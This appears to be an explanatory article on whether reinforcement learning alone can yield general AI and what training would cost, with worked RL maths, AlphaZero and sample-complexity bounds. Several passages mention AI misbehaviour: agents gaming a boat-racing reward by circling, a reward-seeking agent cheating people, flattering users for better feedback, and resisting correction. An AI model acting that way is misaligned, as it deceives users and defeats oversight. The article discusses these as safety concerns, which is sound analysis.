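# Can reinforcement learning alone produce general AI, and what would the training cost?

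## What reinforcement learning is and what "alone" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored high. Some researchers think this process will produce general AI if the system gets enough experience. Others say that it would take billions of attempts, which few could afford, and that a machine must first learn from what people have already written and filmed. Investors have backed both sides. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until that year, raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that plans to use no human data. Today's large language models instead get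 most of their knowledge from human text and are trained by reward afterwards.

General AI means a system that can do, or learn to do, most intellectual and practical tasks a person can. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) cites a similar definition, which requires an agent to be able to learn a broad range of tasks and do them at least as well as people. A program that proves theorems but cannot clear a table does not qualify. Including practical tasks makes a large difference to the training cost, because physical tasks like clearing a table are harder to reproduce in a computer than theorem proving is.

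### The loop of action and reward

The agent is the system that learns and acts, and the environment is everything it acts on and observes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the agent updates its internal state and chooses again. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers (parameters) set the probability of each action. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as only the part that makes decisions, so even a robot's body, including its cameras and motors, belongs to the environment.

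A step is one action and its result. An episode, or trial, is one whole attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or one try at lifting a cup.

The reward is the number the agent receives after acting. It can carry information at every step or only at the end. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi, received 0 on every move before the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the room.

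Since a good action may pay off only much later, the agent tries to increase the whole sum of rewards to come, which the field calls the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 for an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 for one that needs 17, so the agent prefers the quicker route. At γ = 0 the agent pursues only the next reward. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 looks ahead about two seconds. To plan across an eight-hour working day, the same robot would need a γ of about 0.9999965, and it would have to work out which of its 288,000 actions led to the reward.

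The value function helps with that. It gives the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps to its policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts the two quantities: reward measures performance now, value measures it over the long run, and an effective agent chooses by value. One common way to learn values is temporal difference learning, which corrects the estimate V after every step:

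V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here, s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose a robot has its fingers around a cup, a state with an estimated value of 0.6. It lifts the cup, receives no reward yet, and reaches the state "cup in the air", which has an estimated value of 0.9. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier state rises to about 0.63, so the robot learns before the episode ends.

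Reinforcement learning does not require the agent to predict its environment. A model-free method adjusts the policy or the values directly from what happened. A model-based method also trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and uses it to test actions before taking them. According to Murphy, the reason to do this is that model-free methods can have poor sample efficiency, meaning they may need a great many interactions to find a good policy. This is a problem when each interaction is expensive. Planning in a world model replaces some real attempts with simulated ones, but Transformer reports that so far this works only in fairly short and specific tasks. The world model also has to be learned, usually from experience, and its mistakes can pass into the policy.

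### One update, worked by hand

A robot has to pick up a mug and knows two grasps, one by the handle and one by the rim. Its policy has a single parameter, θ, and it chooses the handle with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

This S-shaped function is the sigmoid. At the start θ = 0, so each grasp has probability 0.5. The robot happens to try the handle, lifts the mug, and gets a reward of 1.

REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, changes θ by the learning rate, times the return, times the slope of ln p with respect to θ. For the sigmoid that slope is 1 − p, here 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5:

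change in θ = 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.56

A reward of −1 would have pushed θ down by 0.25 and the probability to about 0.44. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates the same step with a learning rate of 1 and warns that this is far too large for practical use. Real systems take smaller steps, so they need more of them.

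The probability of the rim grasp fell from 0.5 to 0.44, although the robot never tried it and it might be the better grasp. An agent of this kind learns only from what it tried, and each success makes it a little less likely to try anything else. The robot is making one choice between two options, with an immediate and perfectly reliable reward. Even in the easiest case, where the handle always works and the rim never earns a reward, it needs 20 successful handle grasps before p passes 0.9, which takes about 26 attempts on average.

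Agents therefore have to explore. The simplest method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. Osband and colleagues built a test called "deep sea" that shows how badly this can fail. The agent starts at the top left of a grid with N rows and N columns and drops one row per step, moving left or right. It earns the reward of +1 only if it moves right at every step, but each move right carries a small penalty, so the immediate rewards favour moving left. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability 2^(−N) in any episode, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a million billion for N = 50. Of the three algorithms they compared, only the one designed for exploration still worked well as the grid grew. They designed the grid to make random search fail, so it exaggerates the problem, but any long task that gives a reward only on completion poses a somewhat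 similar one.

### Pretraining

Pretraining means training a network to predict recorded data, before any learning by reward. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), or a stretch of video and predicts the next frame. The recording contains the right answer, so every prediction can be corrected. A page of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand corrections, while a 200-move game of Go, under AlphaZero's reward, provides a single +1 or −1 for all the moves, good and bad.

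A network in pretraining can also learn the right token without having guessed it, whereas the robot with the mug had to try the rim before it could learn anything good about it.

Recorded data is limited because it shows someone else acting. A film of a person lifting mugs doesn't show what this particular robot's fingers would have done, or the mistakes it will make. Transformer contrasts language models, which have taken in every book on driving and still cannot drive a car, with the systems in Waymo's robotaxis, which learn from experience and have covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of virtual ones.

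### Three claims under one word

People who argue over whether reinforcement learning "alone" will suffice often have different claims in mind, and evidence against one can leave another untouched.

The most literal claim is that an agent can reach general AI with no human data. It would start from a random network and learn everything by reward, which is called reinforcement learning from scratch. AlphaZero, the model case, learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play) and studied no human games. People still gave it the rules of each game, designed its network and decided that winning was the goal. Ineffable Intelligence is betting that the same approach extends from board games to almost everything. Most of the practical objections are strongest against this claim. They concern how many episodes a blank network needs, whether a simulator (a program that stands in for the real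 environment) can supply them, whether robots can gather what simulators leave out, and who can pay. The argument that learning from recorded data must come first contradicts the claim directly.

A more modest claim is that reward is the main source of the abilities models gain after pretraining. Developers now train language models on tasks with a verifiable reward, which a program can compute by checking a proof or running a software test, for example. Transformer credits this practice with much of the models' recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what they know still comes from pretraining on human data. Whether that supports the claim depends on whether one counts skill or knowledge. The number of episodes a blank network needs is weak evidence either way, because a pretrained agent starts out competent and finds rewards far sooner. The dispute is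 over how many human tasks have answers a program can check, and whether this training creates new abilities or draws out ones already learned in pretraining.

Silver and colleagues make a different kind of claim, about what intelligence is. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that abilities such as perception, language and planning can all be understood as serving to maximise reward. They start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The hypothesis allows for inherited knowledge, and they give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if every attempt to train an agent from scratch failed. They separately conjecture that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich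 enough environment would come to show general intelligence. Evidence about the number of trials needed and their price can weaken only this conjecture.

Objections to the theory itself are mostly conceptual. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues that intelligence involves weighing conflicting objectives, which an agent may not learn to do by maximising a single number. It proposes a list of rewards instead. Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis is easily confused with Silver and colleagues' theory, but it holds only that any goal can be expressed as maximising a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. Even if every goal can be written as a reward, pursuing that reward may not produce the abilities needed to achieve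 it.

### What goes into the cost

Training by reward has the same cost structure whether the agent starts blank or pretrained:

total cost = number of episodes × (cost of environment time + cost of the agent's computation per episode) + cost of network updates + cost of building the environment and its reward

Environment time is the time needed to run the world for one episode. It is measured in robot-hours for physical robots, where one robot-hour is one machine operating for one hour, and in computer time for simulators. The agent's computation is the computation used to choose actions, including any planning. In a board game, running the environment takes almost no computation and choosing actions takes up most of the total, as it can for a language model that writes a long solution to every problem. Network updates are the arithmetic that changes the network's parameters, such as adding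 0.25 to θ, repeated across billions of parameters.

The last term, which covers building the simulator or test suite and deciding what earns a reward, is easy to forget. A careless choice here wastes the rest of the money. *Transformer* recounts that in OpenAI's early days, researchers watched agents in a boat-racing game drive in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that each episode is one robot grasp lasting 30 seconds and that a robot-hour costs $10. A million episodes then take about 8,300 robot-hours and cost about $83,000 in environment time, which a university laboratory might afford. A billion episodes cost $83 million and would occupy one robot for about 950 years, so they would also require a fleet of robots. A good simulator makes each episode cheaper but the environment more expensive to build. A world model can reduce the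 number of episodes but requires more computation.

Pretraining also cuts the number of episodes needed, but its cost must be added to the total. Developers could scrape much of the text they needed from the internet. Recordings of physical work are scarcer, and Transformer reports that startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

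## The view that reward and experience are enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues propose that a single training problem, maximising reward, covers all mental abilities. Researchers have usually trained each ability with its own problem, such as labelling photographs for perception or parsing sentences for language. An animal in a complicated world cannot feed itself well unless it can see, remember, plan and cope with other animals. Silver and colleagues expect that an artificial agent in a rich enough environment likewise cannot maximise its reward without perception, language and social skill.

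### From clean plates to conversation

"Reward Is Enough" illustrates the argument with a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn any reward, the robot has to tell dirty plates from clean ones despite clutter, glare and dried-on food, and then pick them up. It earns more if it remembers where the utensils are and understands conversation well enough to predict mess from talk of a dinner party. The best robot would also learn to persuade children to make less mess. Language and social skill both increase the robot's total reward, even though nobody set them as goals.

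Silver and colleagues claim that almost any reward will produce intelligence if the environment is rich enough. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. It would have to recognise pebbles, travel to beaches and understand how tides move stones. To do very well, it might persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or build a corporation. The example keeps the hypothesis from being trivial because the agent is rewarded only for pebbles, not for any of these abilities. A designer can always produce a specific behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving an agent a reward for each grammatical sentence.

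"Reward is enough" also argues that other methods fall short. A network that only predicts what it will see next has no rule for choosing an action. Recordings mainly cover what someone has already done, so even a huge collection of films of squirrels gathering nuts would hardly show how to build a nut harvester.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis that reward is enough so vague that it is almost meaningless. He complains that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and keep repeating that the abilities we observe are consistent with reward. He has a point, because if an agent trained by reward never learned to talk, a defender could answer that the environment was too poor or that the agent had not really maximised its reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains knowledge,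 language or even learning, and sees an overlap with radical behaviourism, which explained behaviour by its history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviourists treated language in a similar way, but say their own approach differs because the agent may build up an internal state, such as a memory or a model of the world, and use it to decide.

### How AlphaZero learns

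The main evidence for this view comes from board games. AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, learned by repeating a cycle of search, play and retraining.

The system is built around one neural network. It takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

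Before each move, the program looks ahead with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It follows one imagined line of play at a time and builds up a tree of positions. At every branch it picks the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. "Total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves from that position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into the Q of every move that led there.

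Suppose c = 1, and the search has tried move A eight times and move B once. The network gave A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and the average values so far are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. A then scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and B scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.75, so the search tries B next. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 tries per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. If B's average value stayed high, A might end with 400 tries and B with 1,200. The search would then give A a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75, compared with the network's 0.7 and 0.3.

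The program chooses moves for both sides from these recommendations until the game ends, and the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Retraining then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, the loss, on positions from recent games:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here π is the search's recommended probabilities and p is the network's own. If the network valued the position above at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term is about 0.99, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The retrained network guides the next searches, so they recommend better moves, and the cycle repeats.

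The search provides much of the information that a single win or loss leaves out by producing a separate target for every position, without human input. It can do this because the program knows the rules and can calculate the position each imagined move would lead to.

### With and without human games

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran this cycle for three days and millions of games, starting from random play. After 36 hours their program, AlphaGo Zero, had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee for several months, starting with human games. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

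That score overstates the effect of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the team compared designs on the same training data, a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. Merging two networks into one added roughly 600 more.

Two other comparisons are fairer. The team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. It had only imitated people, however. The second opponent, AlphaGo Master, had also learned from its own games. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for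 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Master started with human games and still beat top professionals 60–0 online. Its rating was 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Human data was therefore unnecessary in Go and perhaps a slight handicap, but there is no reason in these results to think that it severely limits an agent that goes on to learn by reward.

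In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with nearly identical settings for each. The resulting program, AlphaZero, overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. But they trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that learned chess cannot play Go. This is good evidence that one learning method can work in many domains, but weaker evidence that the method produces a general agent.

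Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding. DeepMind later made a breakthrough in protein folding with AlphaFold, but it trained that system on protein structures that scientists had already worked out.

### What games supply that the world does not

In an appendix to the Go paper, Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge they built into AlphaGo Zero. The most important item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which let the program work out the exact board position after any move it considered in its search. A kitchen robot has no comparable set of rules for predicting what a wet glass will do when it squeezes a little harder.

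Games are also easy to restart. After a loss, the program can reset the board and try again using only more computation, while a robot that breaks a glass has lost the glass and has to clean up the pieces.

A game also gives an exact score, although even Go needed some care. Human scoring conventions don't give a clear result if the game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territories, so the team trained the program on a formal scoring system that works for any final position. Nobody has a comparable formula for a clean kitchen, and inspectors who check it occasionally will disagree with each other.

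Self-play has another advantage over a task like washing dishes, which doesn't get harder as the robot improves. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent, so the games stay challenging throughout training.

DeepMind later removed one of these aids. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned its own model of each game and planned with that model instead of the game's rules. It still trained on the real games, which it could restart freely and which gave exact scores.

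### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton conceded that agents of this kind had never progressed from simulated problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models handled a huge range of open-ended tasks by learning from human text, but Silver and Sutton think that this change lost the agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They describe an agent that would have both that range and the ability to discover.

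Such an agent would learn from one long stream of experience. Language models, they wrote, mostly handled short exchanges and carried little over from one to the next. A health assistant that learned this way would follow a user's sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice based on what worked. It might accept a worse result this week to get a better one next year.

The agent would also act outside a chat window, by running code, using a computer through a screen and keyboard as a person does, operating a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.

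The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. Silver and Sutton call these grounded rewards, in contrast to the judgement of an expert who rates an answer before anyone has tried it. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from people who ate the cake rather than from an expert who read the recipe. People can supply grounded rewards as long as they report what happened to them. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are a large part of that experience. Exam results, heart rate, energy use, profit and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as rewards.

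Finally, the agent would plan with a world model learned from its own stream of experience. Before recommending a gym, the health assistant would predict how the user's pulse and sleep might change, and it would correct the model when the prediction was wrong.

Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human data limits how capable an agent can become. They say that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't include theorems nobody has found yet. Human raters who judge ideas before they are tested will also reject good ones they don't understand. In Silver and Sutton's example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these stages by testing their ideas against the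 world, so an agent that cannot run such tests will keep the errors of the people it learned from.

This argument is persuasive about pure imitation, but less so about systems that start with human data and then learn by reward. Silver and Sutton's own best example is one of these systems. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then produced some 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports the claim that reward can supply most of an agent's skill after pretraining, but doesn't show that an agent could succeed without human data to start from.

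### Two companies and two sources of experience

Silver and Sutton have since founded separate companies, which differ over where the experience should come from.

Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans to train its agents in simulations. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. He wants a "superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company intends to use the same methods that DeepMind used for its game-playing programs. Three of the cofounders it added in September 2026, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, worked with Silver on DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

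Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's introduction to a podcast interview, the two consider synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant correction. Their agents would therefore keep learning for as long as they operate.

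A neural network that learns a new task tends to forget how to do older ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his research group that regularly resets a few of the network's least useful units to random values. The group designed the algorithm for a related problem, in which a network trained for a very long time gradually becomes unable to learn anything new, so it is unclear whether it also cures forgetting.

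The 2025 joint paper was compatible with both positions. Its hypothetical science agent ran both simulations and real experiments, and one suggested reward came from a materials simulator. The companies have had to choose, and the choice determines what they must pay for. If Silver is right, an agent can collect centuries of experience in a few days, provided someone builds simulators good enough to learn from. If Sutton and Javed are right, much of the experience has to come from the real world in real time, and the agent must learn a great deal from each hour of it. The public evidence for either programme is still mostly the founders' earlier work, and Silver's best results come from games, which can be simulated perfectly.

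### Can one number express every goal?

*Scalar reward is not enough*, by Peter Vamplew and his co-authors, objects to a single reward partly on mathematical grounds. Silver and his co-authors had suggested that a reward could combine several aims by giving each a weight. The paper replies that a weighted sum cannot find every sensible compromise.

Suppose a kitchen robot can work in three ways, each scored for cleanliness and quiet. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. Many households would choose the third. But if cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the weighted totals for the first two are 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. The third always totals 4, so it never has the highest total, whatever the weights.

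Setting the reward to the lower of the two marks fixes this case, because the balanced robot then gets 4 and the others get 0. The problem came from adding the marks, and a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum of aims.

Strict priorities are harder to handle. Suppose a family insists that saving time never justifies any added risk of scalding a child. If a designer sets a penalty of M points for a scald, and a faster way of working earns g extra points, the robot will choose the faster way whenever it adds less than g/M to the probability of a scald. A larger M lowers this threshold but never to zero.

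*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues, generalizes this. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes, including uncertain ones, and proves that a reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. First, the agent must be able to compare any two outcomes. Second, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Third, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options must not reverse a preference. Fourth, no outcome may count infinitely more than another. The fifth condition concerns how delay affects a comparison. The family's rule about scalding breaks the fourth condition, so no ordinary reward captures it, though a large enough penalty comes close.

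David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They also gave an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. The lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) cover the paper.

For example, suppose a patrol robot alternates between two rooms and must always turn the same way, either left in both or right in both. In the first room, the reward is *a* for left and *b* for right. In the second, it is *c* for left and *d* for right. The two acceptable patterns have total rewards of *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two unacceptable ones have *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs sum to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so whatever the four numbers are, the acceptable patterns cannot both have higher rewards than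 the unacceptable ones.

The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on which way the robot turned last time. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues let the environment, which issues the reward, depend on everything that has happened so far. Abel's result is therefore more a warning to anyone who designs simple rewards than an objection to the hypothesis.

*Scalar reward is not enough* describes animals as having many separate drives that work on different time scales, such as pain, which calls for an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. The paper also accepts that evolution selects only for reproductive success. A defender of the view that reward is enough can take this as a concession, since a single criterion was apparently enough to produce animals with many drives. But evolution needed vast populations and hundreds of millions of years, so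 the example is little help to anyone training an agent on a limited budget.

A forum post, *Reward Is Not Enough*, uses birdsong to show the difficulty of training a single brain with one reward signal. Suppose a young bird is designed to learn singing by reward, and gets more reward the better it sounds. The bird also has to decide how long to practise and how long to look for food. If the same signal both trains its singing and guides that decision, a bird that sings badly might give up practising just when it needs practice most. Separate signals would avoid this, but somebody would have to design them.

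### What is possible and what training can reach

Theorists have defined an ideal reward-maximising agent for every environment a computer could simulate. Silver and colleagues note that nobody can compute what such an agent would do. This work shows that maximising reward can be enough for intelligence in principle and still be useless as a method.

Their argument about the kitchen robot has a similar gap. They say that whatever maximises the reward must have the abilities that the reward requires, but training rarely reaches the maximum. Suppose that the robot earns 95 points out of a possible 100 by wiping and stacking, and that charming the children would earn it two more. It would need social skills for a perfect score, but it can reach 95 points without any. Its first clumsy remarks to a four-year-old will earn nothing, so training will do little to reinforce further attempts.

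The pebble collector has the same problem on a larger scale, because it would have to take thousands of correct steps to set up a corporation before it gained a single extra pebble. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent cannot learn from a very long stream of experience without feedback along the way. They expect the agent to produce some of that feedback itself, through value estimates and predictions of what it will observe, and to learn quickly by watching others. They don't guarantee how much experience it would need, and they agree that one can construct environments in which learning fails, but they conjecture that it would not fail in rich natural environments.

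### Human values and learning by reward

A language model learns a good deal from human writing about what people value and what they consider cruel. An agent that starts blank and learns by reward alone lacks this source, so it would treat people well only as far as doing so earned reward. The pebble collector, meant to show how intelligence arises, also illustrates this danger, because its reward does not penalise stripping a beach or cheating the people who help. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has raised this concern about Silver and Sutton's proposal. *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew and his co-authors, adds that even if a single reward could produce general AI, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make it the wrong way to do so.

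Silver and Sutton answer that the reward can change. In their sketch, a second neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust that combination, shifting the reward towards whatever leaves users more satisfied. Silver and Sutton think this would let people stop an agent that was making too many paperclips, to use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, well before it had consumed the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that a system that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

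The scheme works only if users give honest feedback in time to correct the agent. An agent can get better reports by helping users or by flattering them, and the reports alone may not show which it did. The reports also don't cover harm to people who are not users. Feedback can easily correct a small error that someone notices, but a serious error may go unnoticed until the agent can resist correction.

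Silver and Sutton see the slowness of the physical world as another safeguard. Trials of a new drug, for example, still take time, and such delays may limit how fast an AI system can improve itself. This safeguard would be weaker for agents that learn in fast simulations, as Ineffable's are meant to.

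## The objection that trial and error needs too many trials

The main practical objection to reinforcement learning from scratch is the number of attempts it would take. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, a survey of applications, names sample efficiency, exploration and credit assignment (working out which actions earned the reward) among the challenges that stand in the way of wide use. Applied to general AI, the objection runs as follows:

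1. An agent that starts from scratch finds good behaviour only by trying it.
2. Useful behaviour is rare among all the things an agent could do in the world.
3. So the agent has to evaluate billions of scenarios.
4. These scenarios must come from an accurate simulation of the world or from a huge number of robots.
5. Both cost so much that only the largest companies and governments can attempt the training.

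People who would begin with recorded data usually accept premise 1 and conclude that an agent should not start from scratch. Measured trial counts test premise 3. Disputes over simulators and robot fleets concern premise 4, and the dispute over prices concerns premise 5. Theorists have proved how many attempts certain kinds of task require, and these proofs help with the step from premises 1 and 2 to premise 3.

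### Thirty choices

Suppose a task consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, and the agent gets a reward only if all 30 are right. There are 2^30 possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion, so an agent that guesses at random needs about that many attempts on average. It can halve that number by never repeating a sequence, but it cannot do better, because each failure rules out only one sequence.

Now suppose the agent finds out after each choice whether it was right. Guessing until a choice is right takes two tries on average, so all 30 choices take about 60 tries.

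A simulator that runs a million attempts a second would get through the billion random guesses in 18 minutes. But if the task had 60 choices, the same simulator would need more than 36,000 years. Making a simulator a million times faster lets it handle only 20 more choices in the same time.

The example assumes that exactly one sequence works, but many everyday tasks, such as washing a plate, can be done in many acceptable ways. If one sequence in a thousand earned the reward, random guessing would succeed after about a thousand attempts. Premise 2 therefore can't support premise 3 without a number, because "rare" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

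*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves a general version for environments without chance events. With A possible actions at each of T steps, one method can solve any such environment in about A^T/2 episodes, and every method needs about that many in at least one environment. The hard environments are those where only one sequence of actions leads to a reward, as in the example of the 30 choices.

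### Counting states instead of sequences

Trying every sequence of moves is wasteful when many of them lead to the same place. In the "deep sea" grid that Osband and colleagues built, 50 rows allow 2^50 sequences, but the grid has only 2,500 cells. An agent that remembers what each move does in each cell can work out the best route without trying all the others.

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, calculated how much experience this kind of learning takes, and published a journal version as *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the number of samples grows as

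S × A / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²)

S is the number of states and A the number of actions, so S × A counts every action in every state. With a discount factor of γ, the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The tolerance ε is the error in the return that the designer will accept. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100 when γ = 0.99, so ε = 1 is 1% of the maximum. A sample is one step, not a whole episode.

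For a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this gives

10⁶ × 10 / (0.01³ × 1²) = 10¹³

A robot that acts ten times a second would take more than 30,000 years to collect ten trillion steps.

The formula leaves out large factors. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in the 2013 proof that no method can beat this rate. They prove the same rate for an agent that decides in advance how often to test each action. If the designer accepts a 5% risk of failure, the constants in their theorems imply that 3 × 10¹⁷ samples always suffice in the example above, and that no such agent can guarantee success with fewer than about 2.4 billion. The figure of 10¹³ is therefore useful for showing how the number of samples grows, but it is a poor estimate of how many are needed.

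Azar and colleagues assume that the agent can sample the result of any action in any state. This makes learning easier than it is for a real robot, which has to reach a state before it can test an action there.

In another respect the setting is much harder than reality, because the agent learns about every state separately. Moving one cup two centimetres to the left creates a new state, about which the agent knows nothing. A kitchen with 20 objects, each in one of ten places, already has 10²⁰ states. In practice, a robot would be trained with a neural network, which generalises by applying what it learned in one state to similar ones.

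### When a good representation does not help

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) showed in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that generalisation, the obvious reply to the formula, does not always remove the need for exponentially many trials.

They used a branching tree much like the 30 choices. The agent starts at the top, goes left or right at each of H levels, and finds a reward of 1 at only one place at the bottom. It also receives a list of numbers describing each state. This is a good representation because, for any policy, some weighted sum of the numbers predicts the return to within a small error. The number of episodes the agent needs still grows roughly as 2^H, as long as the permitted error is above a certain threshold.

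The agent still needs many trials because the lists for different states are almost unrelated, so it learns almost nothing about the other places at the bottom by visiting one of them. The list of numbers for the winning place would serve as good weights, but the agent can't find those weights until it finds that place. Even knowing exactly where every move leads helps little, because the agent still doesn't know where the reward is.

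Changing the assumptions slightly can remove the problem. In environments without chance events, if the representation predicts the best achievable returns perfectly, the number of episodes needed grows only as a power of H. Watching an expert can have a similar effect. In the 30-choice task, one recording of a success would show all the correct choices.

Du and colleagues say that their hard cases are not unusual, because almost any representation drawn at random for the tree produces one. But the reward in the tree is in an arbitrary place, with no clues nearby. A robot that almost grasps a cup is usually in a state that looks much like success, and a network can learn from the resemblance.

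### How much an agent learns from one episode

Information theory offers another way to count. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If success has probability p, the average information per episode is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt gives an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success, p, is 0.5, but only about 0.011 bits when p = 0.001, because an expected failure teaches very little. A random attempt at the 30-choice task gives about 0.00000003 bits. The agent needs 30 bits to know all the answers, so dividing 30 by 0.00000003 gives roughly a billion attempts again.

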